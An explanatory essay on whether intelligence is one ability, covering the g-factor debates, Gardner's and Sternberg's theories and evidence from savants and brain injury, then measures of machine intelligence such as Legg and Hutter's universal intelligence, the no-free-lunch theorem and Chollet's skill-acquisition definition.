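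Carroll replied that some positions for the axes are better than others. Thurstone had looked for "simple structure", in which each test loads highly on few factors and close to zero on the others. The rotated axes in the table don't quite achieve this, because every test still has a loading of 0.2 on the wrong axis. We can remove these loadings by letting the two axes lean towards each other. Each vocabulary test then has a loading of 0.82 on the verbal factor and zero on the spatial one, and the shapes tests are the other way round. But the two factors now correlate at 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or 0.47, and a general factor one level up can account for that correlation.

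Gould also claimed that this higher-level g rarely accounts for more than a small part of the information in a set of tests. Carroll called this an egregious error and estimated that g typically makes up about half of the variance a test shares with other tests. In the example, it makes up 47 percent.

Gould had anticipated the return of g at a higher level. He called it "merely a fancier way of acknowledging" that nearly all mental tests correlate positively. That description is fair, but it undermines his argument from rotation. If higher-level g is another way of describing the positive correlations, no choice of axes can remove it, because rotation doesn't change the correlations.

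Gould's charge of reification is stronger against the claim that g has a single cause. He pointed out that factor analysis would give the same result whether g reflected inherited differences or advantages such as good schools and enough to eat. Carroll agreed that factor analysis cannot separate heredity from environment, and that any causal role for a factor is a hypothesis that needs other evidence. But he denied that factor analysts commonly made the mistake Gould described, and compared factors to abstractions such as gravity and mass. Jensen (1982), in *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons*, likewise accused Gould of attacking opponents who did not exist, although Spearman had in fact proposed that g was a mental energy.

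### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

In the 1940s Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, proposed that g was two abilities: fluid intelligence, for unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, for using what one has learned. The best evidence for this division is that performance on tests of fluid reasoning begins to fall in early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge remain stable or improve for decades. Since a single capacity could not rise and fall at the same time, at least two things must change with age.

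How the two abilities relate to g is less clear. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) cited findings that fluid intelligence and g are largely the same. If so, fluid intelligence is not one of several abilities beneath g, and it is not on the same level as crystallised intelligence. They also analysed the results of 42 tests taken by 436 adults. A model they had developed from an older one by the British psychologist Philip E. Vernon fitted the results better than Cattell's did. Their model has verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities, with g above them.

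Cattell's student John Horn added more broad abilities to the original two, including short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Carroll's 1993 survey of more than 460 sets of test results produced almost the same list. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, an article on mental decline among American judges, the two men's different approaches both produced eight to ten broad abilities. But Carroll placed g above these abilities, while Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction that corresponded to no ability or mechanism in the brain.

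In 1997 the American psychologist Kevin McGrew combined the two theories in what became the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. Knowing the meanings of words, for example, is a narrow ability that belongs to crystallised intelligence, which belongs to g. Researchers still revise the lower levels. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) counts more than 80 narrow abilities, and reports that the broad ability of long-term retrieval is now divided into learning efficiency and fluency in recalling what one has learned.

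The hierarchy became the common compromise partly because people can use it without settling the argument about g. A school psychologist investigating why a child struggles with reading can look at the scores for memory and auditory processing, and a test publisher can report a total score. Artificial intelligence researchers have also used the broad abilities to define artificial general intelligence.

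Statistics do not decide conclusively between theories with a general factor (g), like Carroll's, and theories without one, like Horn's. Eight broad abilities have 28 correlations among them. Horn's kind of theory can list all 28, while Carroll's approximates them from eight loadings on g. Kovacs and Conway (2016) explained that the model with g is a restricted version of the model without it. The model with g therefore can never fit the data better, but it is simpler and may fit nearly as well.

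Carroll had doubts about g. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) quotes later work in which Carroll asked whether g might be "merely a mathematical artifact" and said nobody had proved it to be a true ability independent of the more specific ones. Someone who accepts the hierarchy accepts the correlation claim, but can still reject the single-cause claim, as Horn did.

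### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Horn and Carroll both worked with test scores, which the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner considered only part of the evidence. He wanted to know which abilities people need to become musicians, dancers, scientists or therapists. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalistic intelligence, the skill of recognising and classifying living things.

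Gardner judged each candidate by eight criteria:

- Brain damage can destroy or spare it separately.
- Some people, such as prodigies and savants, are exceptional at it.
- It has an identifiable core operation, as music has sensitivity to pitch.
- It develops in a characteristic way from novice to expert.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Psychological experiments support its separateness.
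- Results from mental tests support its separateness.
- People can express it in symbols, such as words, numbers or musical notation.

An ability did not have to meet all eight criteria, and Gardner used his own judgement to decide whether it met enough of them. This makes his list hard to refute, because correlations between tests bear on only one criterion. But he also described the intelligences as relatively independent of one another, and if they are, scores on tests of different intelligences should be only weakly correlated.

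Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip A. Vernon tested Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences in 2006. They gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. Visser reports in *Beyond g*, her thesis on the same question, that the participants also took a test of general ability and that most domains included nonverbal measures. If the intelligences were independent, the two musical tests should have correlated with each other and with little else. Instead, the researchers found a large general factor, g. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on it, and the bodily-kinesthetic tests loaded much less. After the researchers removed the effect of g, the two tests in most domains had only a little in common.

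Gardner responds to such correlations by arguing that most tests rely on language and logic, whatever they are meant to measure. Riot IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind* quotes him acknowledging that almost every test of ability correlates at least slightly with the others, and complains that he then dismisses the evidence. Gardner's objection to the tests is reasonable, since a written test of social understanding, for instance, may partly test reading. But it is less convincing against a study that used nonverbal measures in most domains. To support his view, Gardner would need better tests whose scores were nearly unrelated.

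Visser and her colleagues' results suggest that the correlation claim holds well among tasks that require thinking, but much less well when coordination is included. Defenders of g usually say that coordination is a talent rather than an intelligence. Gardner replies that it is arbitrary to call skill with words an intelligence and skill with the body a talent. Whichever word is used, ranking people across all eight of his domains would require choosing how much weight to give each one, as in the decathlon.

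### Sternberg's practical intelligence

In 1985 Robert Sternberg, then at Yale University, published a theory that divides intelligence into three abilities. Analytical intelligence is what conventional tests measure, creative intelligence is for dealing with novelty, and practical intelligence is for coping with everyday life. Practical intelligence has attracted the most attention, because Sternberg and his colleagues claimed that it predicts success at least as well as IQ does.

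They measured practical intelligence mainly through tacit knowledge, the things people need to know to succeed in a job or community but are rarely taught directly. In a test for managers, for example, candidates read about a problem at work and rate several possible responses. They score well if their ratings are close to those of successful managers.

Linda Gottfredson, an American psychologist and defender of g, criticized Sternberg's theory of practical intelligence in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003). She argued that the theory's two main propositions were plausible only if one ignored a great deal of contrary evidence, and that its six main empirical claims depended on selective reporting of results. The studies of tacit knowledge covered only five occupations, which she thought too few to show that practical intelligence was as general as g. According to Riot IQ, she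 also objected that Sternberg needed practical intelligence to be specific to a context, so that it would differ from g, and also to help across many contexts, so that it would count as an intelligence.

In *Academic and practical intelligence* (2004), Grigorenko and others in Sternberg's group tested Yup'ik teenagers in Alaska. Rural teenagers knew more than those from larger towns about practical matters such as hunting and weather, but did worse on a test of crystallised intelligence. The rural teenagers' practical knowledge also predicted how highly adults and other teenagers rated their skills. This is good evidence that a conventional test can miss abilities that matter a great deal where someone lives. It does not establish a general practical ability, since people who grow up hunting will know more about hunting anyway. To establish one, the researchers would have to show that people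 who quickly learn to hunt also quickly learn to manage an office, and that general ability does not fully explain the link.

Grigorenko and colleagues accepted that conventional tests predict performance in many situations, and they did not propose replacing those tests. In this modest version of the theory, IQ tests do not measure some useful knowledge and skill, and few defenders of g would deny that.

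### Savants and brain injuries

Two of Gardner's criteria concern people who seem to have one ability without the others. Kim Peek, an American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, memorised thousands of books and could give the day of the week for almost any date, but needed his father's help to get dressed. Darold Treffert and Daniel Christensen reported in 2005 that his overall IQ was 87, and that his scores on individual parts of the test ranged from superior to severely impaired.

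A correlation between abilities allows for exceptions such as savants, but savants may be too common to be ordinary exceptions. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, only about two in every million people who score 60 on the first will score at least 140 on the second. In a 1977 survey of American institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, about one resident in 2,000 had a savant skill. The comparison is rough, since many of these skills were striking only next to the person's disability, and hardly anyone else practises calendar calculation for years. Still, it suggests that something in savants separates one ability from the rest, and that some kinds of outstanding performance don't require general ability. Spearman's model can accommodate this, because it gives each score a specific part as well as a general one.

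Brain injuries provide clearer evidence, because doctors can often compare a patient before and after. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but his IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years after it. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose brain damage had left them unable to tell who did what in a sentence such as "the man killed the lion." They could still subtract correctly, even when the order of the numbers mattered.

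These cases show that the brain uses more than one mechanism for thinking. The single-cause claim could still be true, because it is about why people differ from one another. Someone who loses a leg in an accident keeps both arms, yet people with long arms usually have long legs, because the same genes and childhood diet affect both. In the same way, verbal and numerical ability could depend on separate parts of the brain and still correlate because one influence, such as the general health of nerve cells, affects every part.

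Some brain injuries seem to damage a more general ability. In 1995 John Duncan and colleagues reported on three patients with frontal lobe damage who still had high IQs on a standard test that included many questions on vocabulary and general knowledge. They scored 22 to 38 points lower on a test of fluid reasoning. This supports Cattell's distinction and shows that an overall IQ can hide a serious loss. Larger studies of 241 and 182 patients have linked low general ability to damage in particular frontal and parietal regions and the connections between them.

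### The dispute over "Fractionating Human Intelligence"

In 2012 Adam Hampshire, Adrian Owen and colleagues tried to divide intelligence into components by scanning the brains of 16 healthy people while they did twelve mental tasks. One network of brain regions was most active during tasks that required short-term memory, and another during tasks that required reasoning. More than 44,000 people took the same tasks online, and their scores divided into similar components, plus a verbal one. The researchers concluded that g was unnecessary, since scores could correlate just because most tasks use more than one network. A university announced in a press release that the research "debunks the IQ myth."

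*A comment on "Fractionating Intelligence" and the peer review process* (Haier, Karama and colleagues, 2014) raised the same problem of rotation that had divided Gould and Carroll. Hampshire's team had used a rotation that forced its factors to be independent, then presented their independence as a discovery. Before rotation, the brain data had contained a strong general factor. Haier and colleagues also objected that the study did not report the ages, sexes or range of intelligence of its 16 volunteers.

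In *RE: Comment about 'Fractionating Human Intelligence'*, Hampshire and Owen (2014) replied that brain scans, unlike test scores alone, can show where the factor axes belong. Without rotation, activity in matching regions on the left and right sides of one network correlated at about 0.9 across tasks, while correlations between the two networks were often near zero. The rotated factors from the scans also matched those from the online scores better than any of the 1,000 random arrangements Hampshire and Owen tried. The unrotated general factors from the two sources correlated at only 0.17.

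This is a good argument that the tasks use two networks. But the scans show how much each task engages each network in an average person. The single-cause claim is about whether people who have one network that works well tend to have a second that works well too. Hampshire and Owen accepted that the capacities of separate networks could be highly correlated. They argued that their matching results made it unlikely that a shared influence explained everything, but it could still explain a good deal. Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014), in *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability*, directly compared the two explanations: the underlying abilities are correlated, or they are independent and each test blends several of them.

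The second explanation is Turkheimer's example of two unrelated abilities, but it also suggests what those abilities might be. Even if it is correct, an overall score may still be useful. The anonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, writing for Discover, compared such a score to one for basketball aptitude, which could combine height and agility even though they are different traits.

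## Whether ability across all tasks can be measured by one number

Anyone who combines height and agility into one score for basketball aptitude has to decide how much each should count. The same problem arises with any two abilities, and it gets harder when we compare minds as different as a person's and a chess program's. Computer scientists have tried to avoid it by adding up an agent's success over every possible task, or by measuring how efficiently a system learns rather than how well it performs.

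### Scores without agreed weights

Suppose that three AI systems take a test of translation and a test of chess, each marked out of 100:

| | Translation | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 90 | 40 |
| **System B** | 60 | 60 |
| **System C** | 95 | 65 |

To give each system one number, we must choose a weight w for translation, which leaves 1 − w for chess. A's total is then 90w + 40(1 − w), or 40 + 50w, while B's total is always 60. A is ahead if w is more than 0.4, and B is ahead if it is less. With equal weights, A scores 65 and B scores 60.

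The effect of equal weights depends on how we mark the tests, so they may not be fair. If we marked the chess test out of 200 instead, A would have 80 for chess and B would have 120. With equal weights, B would now win by 90 to 85, although neither system had played differently.

System C beats both others at any weighting and on either marking scheme. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. C dominates A and B, but neither A nor B dominates the other. Mathematicians call this a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Without agreed weights, we can get only a partial order from ability profiles.

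The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström uses "more intelligent" in this way. In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he calls intelligence multidimensional and says that increasing an agent's intelligence should mean increasing it along at least one dimension without decreasing it along any other. On this reading, C is more intelligent than A, but A and B cannot be ranked. Häggström can therefore talk about machines becoming more intelligent without accepting the single-scale claim.

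But dominance becomes rare as we add tasks. Suppose two systems are equally likely to win each task and the results are unrelated. With two tasks, one system will win both half the time. With ten tasks, one system will win them all only once in 512 comparisons.

The choice of tests and weights matters less for people because their scores on different tests correlate positively. Suppose that ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. People's total scores on any five of them will correlate at 0.83 with their totals on the other five, so even drastic changes in the weights will leave most people in roughly the same rank order. If the ten tests were unrelated, the two totals would correlate at zero. This pattern of positive correlations, called the positive manifold, is part of the reason IQ is a useful number despite the arbitrary choices that go into a test.

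### A sum over every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to find weights that would not depend on any culture or species. They defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned this definition into a formula.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test can take this form.

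Legg and Hutter also had to decide how much early rewards should count against later ones. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another experiments for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the experimenter leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoided a general rule for such cases by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The balance between early and late rewards is then built into each environment.

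Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that meets the condition on rewards and is computable, meaning that a computer program could calculate the probabilities of what happens in it.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ. It measures how well the agent does there.
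- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

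Unequal weighting is unavoidable because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments can't give a finite total. Legg and Hutter justified their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its next value is 58. People who answer 10 prefer the simpler rule, and they should score higher on an intelligence measure for doing so.

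A more intelligent agent should do better on average, though not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes one by one and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Because a single environment can favour the less intelligent player, a measure of intelligence has to cover many environments and give more weight to those where the natural conclusion is correct.

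*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments. One reason to doubt it is that Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, whereas the formula also uses it to set how much each success counts. Diagnosing patients takes far more bits to describe than a guessing game with coins, so success in medicine adds very little to an agent's score, however much we care about it.

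The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have paid off before, and usually repeats them, scores higher because it can learn a little in many environments. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, weights them as the formula does, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank, but they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

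The agent with the lowest universal intelligence score is a version of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible, and it has to predict its environment just as well as AIXI does. Universal intelligence therefore measures how good an agent is at earning the rewards its environment gives, and an equally skilful agent that pursued a different goal could score badly.

Legg and Hutter regarded their formula as a definition rather than a test. A test would have to sample environments and estimate their complexity, and Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building one was not straightforward. But a definition would be enough to support the single-scale claim, just as objects had lengths before anyone made a ruler. The more serious question is whether the formula defines one scale or many.

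### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to calculate K we have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program in its own language. Suppose that game X takes 5 bits to describe on one machine and 10 on a second, while game Y takes 10 bits on the first and 5 on the second. Success at X then counts 32 times as much as success at Y on the first machine, and a thirty-second as much on the second. An agent that plays only X will therefore score higher than an agent that plays only Y on the first machine and lower on the second, just as systems A and B changed places when we changed w.

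Any such machine can run another's programs using a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. For many purposes this hardly matters, but a 100-bit translator can change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change which of two agents counted as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how large it could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They treated choosing a machine as choosing a positive weight for every computable environment, with the weights adding up to no more than 1.

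They then showed that a given version of AIXI scores close to 0 under some choice of weights. Consider an environment in which the action this version takes first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment gets 99.9 percent of the weight and all the others share the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. In a related construction, any computable policy, even doing nothing, gets as close as we like to the top score for some choice of weights.

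Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, so we can't avoid choosing weights by relying on dominance instead. Suppose agent P seems to do at least as well as Q everywhere and better somewhere. At some point the two must act differently after seeing the same things. We can then describe an environment that leads both agents to that point, then gives rewards forever after Q's choice and none after P's. Q does better there, so P does not dominate it. In the example with translation and chess, system C dominated A and B only because we had limited the comparison to two tasks. If we include every computable task, A will beat C on some of them.

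An obvious fix is to allow only natural reference machines. Leike and Hutter agreed that the machines in their proofs were unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller had tried to answer this by measuring how easily each machine can simulate the others. He hoped to weight the machines by this measure and get a stable average, but he proved that no such average exists. We could instead require a short translator between our machine and a standard one, but we would have to choose the standard machine, and some rigged machines would still qualify. According to Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine can make AIXI follow a fixed policy whenever that policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, and still need only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer if the favoured policy is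 complicated, but it is short for a simple policy such as doing nothing.

Another repair is to ask whether an agent eventually learns to do well in every environment, rather than how much it earns on a weighted average. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent, described in 2013, meets a standard of this kind whichever reference machine is used. It explores far more than AIXI, and even takes actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter doubted that this was a good standard, because an agent can also meet it by walking into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, so that even a useless policy does as well as any other.

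A more practical approach is to choose questions whose answers depend less on the machine. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. He selected sequences for which one continuation is much simpler than any alternative, so a modest change of machine should not change the right answer. The test gave reasonable results with people. Legg and Hutter objected that a good score does not show that an agent can act successfully in a changing environment.

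Universal intelligence can still be a useful measure, because the worst cases depend on weights that nobody would choose in practice. But the formula was meant to replace our judgement about which tasks matter, and choosing the machine that sets the weights requires the same kind of judgement.

### No free lunch

All search methods perform equally well on average if we treat all problems equally, which may seem safest when no set of weights is clearly right. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 in their no-free-lunch theorem. A search method here examines one point at a time, finds its value and uses the values found so far to decide where to look next. The average is over all possible ways of assigning values to points, and the theorem assumes that a method never looks at the same point twice. Wolpert had earlier proved a similar theorem about methods that learn from examples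 and predict new ones.

Both theorems are easy to check when there are only two points, a and b, and each has the value 0 or 1. This gives four possible functions. Suppose one search method checks a first, another checks b first, and each succeeds if the first value it finds is 1. Suppose also that two learning methods are given the value at a and have to predict the value at b. One predicts the same value, and the other predicts the opposite value.

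| Value at a | Value at b | Look at a first | Look at b first | Predict "same" | Predict "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fails | fails | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | fails | succeeds | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | succeeds | fails | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds | right | wrong |

Each method does well on two of the four functions. Adding more points would not help. Among the functions that fit the values a method has already seen, half have 0 at the next point and half have 1, so those values don't help it predict the next one.

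Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that going uphill is as good a way to find the lowest point in a landscape as going downhill, when results are averaged over all possible landscapes. He makes a similar point about how scientists choose between methods, which is usually by testing them on unseen data and keeping the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst one would work just as well.

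Critics of the idea of general intelligence often cite the theorem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue that no feasible system could be truly general. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, has also argued with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether human intelligence is general. The paper says the theorem rules out several definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. But Legg and Hutter had already replied to this objection in 2007. The theorem assumes that all problems count equally, while their formula gives more weight to simple environments.

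This reply is correct. Suppose we know that the value at b is never higher than the value at a. That leaves three of the four functions. Looking at a first now succeeds on two of them, while looking at b first succeeds on only one. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search methods perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling the points always turns a function in the set into a function in the set. The three functions fail this test because swapping a and b turns the function with value 1 at a and 0 at b into the one we excluded. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to pass it.

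Goldfeder and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on the theorem. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, they say, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a specialist will do better. This is a good argument against being equally good at everything, but a weaker one against universal intelligence, because an agent can spend its effort on the environments with high weights. The weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite, though possibly enormous, number of environments always accounts for nearly the whole score.

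### Why one method can solve many problems

Whether one method can do well on most real problems depends on what those problems have in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems tend to be simple in Legg and Hutter's sense of having short descriptions. If we pick a long string of 0s and 1s at random, the chance that any program could shorten it by ten bits or more is at most one in 512. If we weight all possible data sets equally, almost all the weight therefore falls on noise, from which nobody could learn. Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels in real data sets, such as the names of the objects in a collection of photographs. In most cases the compressed labels and the network needed to recover them together took up much less space than the original labels.

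They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. They took tables of data, such as records of airline delays, turned each row into a small picture and gave the pictures to a type of network built for recognising images. Neighbouring dots in these pictures were unrelated, so the network's design for images didn't help, but it still made good predictions. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that followed simple rules than to complicated ones, and this tendency was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained language models with random settings were more likely to produce simple sequences than complicated ones.

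A system that is good at finding simple patterns will have an advantage on a wide range of real problems, so broad ability is possible in principle. This also helps explain why a single type of network can now do work that used to require separate programs for images, speech and text.

Wolpert would not regard this as a refutation. He wrote in 2020 that showing real problems to be unevenly distributed does not by itself establish which method to use. The method must also fit the distribution, and anyone who appeals to simplicity is assuming something about the world. Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence for both the uneven distribution and the fit, since they find simplicity in the data and in the networks. Their evidence comes from existing data sets, so it cannot prove that future problems will be similar. But this is the philosophical problem of justifying any inference from past to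 future, and it is no worse for artificial intelligence than for the rest of science.

A shared preference for simplicity is still not enough to rank all minds in a single order. In Wolpert's account, a method's performance depends on how closely it fits the problems it faces, so two methods that both beat guesswork can switch ranks when the mix of problems changes. Goldblum and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks. The small one did better on collections with few pictures, and the large one did better on a collection with many. A combination that favoured the small network unless the data clearly required the large one did well on both kinds of collection. It came close to dominating both networks on these tasks, so a more general system is sometimes better than the specialists it replaces. But the comparison covered only a few sets of pictures.

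### Measuring learning instead of skill

The French software engineer François Chollet thinks that measuring performance is a mistake, because developers can get a high score by writing the solution to a task into a program or by giving the program almost unlimited practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has encountered before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this idea as the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs.

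Suppose that two programs start with the same knowledge and both learn to win 80 percent of their games at a new game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 1,000. They are now equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner has shown more intelligence. Deep Blue's chess would show almost none, because its programmers supplied the skill.

Legg and Hutter's formula also favours quick learners, because an agent that learns slowly misses out on rewards. The two definitions differ on whether it matters where the ability comes from. An agent with an impossibly large table of ready-made answers could earn a very high score for universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter said they did not care. Under Chollet's definition, an agent with that much prior knowledge would have hardly any intelligence. His definition seems closer to what we usually mean when we call a child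 bright, but someone who needs a hard problem solved today may reasonably prefer an expert to a quick learner. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

Chollet's definition still requires weights. Suppose that one system needs 2 hours to learn translation and 10 to learn chess, while another needs 5 hours for each. If translation has weight w and chess has weight 1 − w, their average learning times are 10 − 8w hours and 5 hours. As with marks, the ranking depends on the weights, because the first system learns faster on average if w is more than 0.625 and slower if it is less.

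The definition also requires deciding how much prior knowledge is equivalent to how much practice. Chollet measures both with algorithmic information theory, which defines complexity by the length of programs. This gives them a common unit, but the length of a program again depends on the choice of machine. That choice may matter less for a limited set of tasks and ordinary programming languages than for a sum over every computable environment.

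Chollet accepts that his measure applies only to a chosen range of tasks. He recommends comparing AI systems with humans on tasks that people can do, and giving the systems only the kind of basic knowledge that people start with. This is a sensible way to test whether a machine learns as efficiently as we do. We can't use it to judge whether a dolphin is more intelligent than a person, because a dolphin starts with different knowledge and has different things to learn.

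Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a measure based on human tasks should not be called general. They would instead judge AI by how quickly it learns to outperform people at anything important, including things people cannot do at all. That would widen the range of tasks beyond Chollet's, but somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important and how much learning one quickly makes up for learning another slowly.

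## Whether human intelligence is general and whether minds can be ranked

People naturally treat human intelligence as the model of general intelligence, with animals below us on a scale and future machines above us, because one person can learn medicine, plumbing and chess in a lifetime. Some critics argue that no such scale exists. Others argue that human intelligence is specialized and that we mistakenly think it is general.

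### The argument against a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gave a popular version of the argument against the scale. He named eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla, and wrote that we have no scientific evidence for ranking them by intelligence. He said squirrels remember where they put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but are dim in other ways. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

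The philosopher Vincent Müller made a similar point in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, his 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are totally ordered, meaning that for any two agents, either one ranks above the other or they are equal.

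Chilson and Schwitzgebel turned this complaint into an argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. There is no uniquely correct way to divide goals and environments into kinds, or to decide how much each kind should count.
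4. Therefore, any single number for a system's intelligence depends on arbitrary choices.

A defender of g might reject the first premise and say that intelligence is whatever in the brain produces success, not the success itself. If one mechanism produced every kind of success, we could try to measure that mechanism instead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. They point out that seeing where objects are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is not clear that this ability belongs with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of most people's thinking, but including it, they say, would create a composite that we could equally well have built some other way.

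The argument depends most on the third premise. How we divide up tasks matters as much as how we weight them. Suppose one system scores 90 for arithmetic and 40 for vision, while another scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, both average 65. Now suppose we split arithmetic into addition and multiplication, and each system gets its old arithmetic score on both. The first system leads 73 to 60. If we split vision into recognising faces and judging distances instead, the second leads 70 to 57. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence was an attempt to avoid such choices, but it depends on a choice of reference machine.

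Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single number loses much information when abilities correlate weakly, and they cite Gardner for weak correlations among human abilities. This is the least convincing part of their case, since Visser and her colleagues found a large general factor common to most of the abilities on Gardner's own list. But their case doesn't depend on weak correlations in humans, because abilities could correlate strongly among people and still form quite different patterns in octopuses and machines.

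Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using "human level" as the standard for general intelligence. People treated chess as a high point of the intellect until computers mastered it, then decided it wasn't enough. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they can't spell. Humans can't detect electric fields in water, can hold very little in working memory, and would fail at almost everything in the deep sea. They think that calling a language model unintelligent because it can't function in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming humans for doing badly in the ocean.

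### Strange intelligence

If there is no single scale, a machine could surpass people in important ways without first becoming like an average person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this point from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some tasks and falls well below them at others. Her examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can do much more than a chess program but have lacked some abilities of ordinary adults. She warns that if we expect a humanlike machine to come first, a more powerful one may take us by surprise.

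Even someone who believes in a single scale could accept this warning. A machine might match people overall while being much better at some tasks and much worse at others, just as a hiker can get three-quarters of the way up a mountain by an unusual path. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit.

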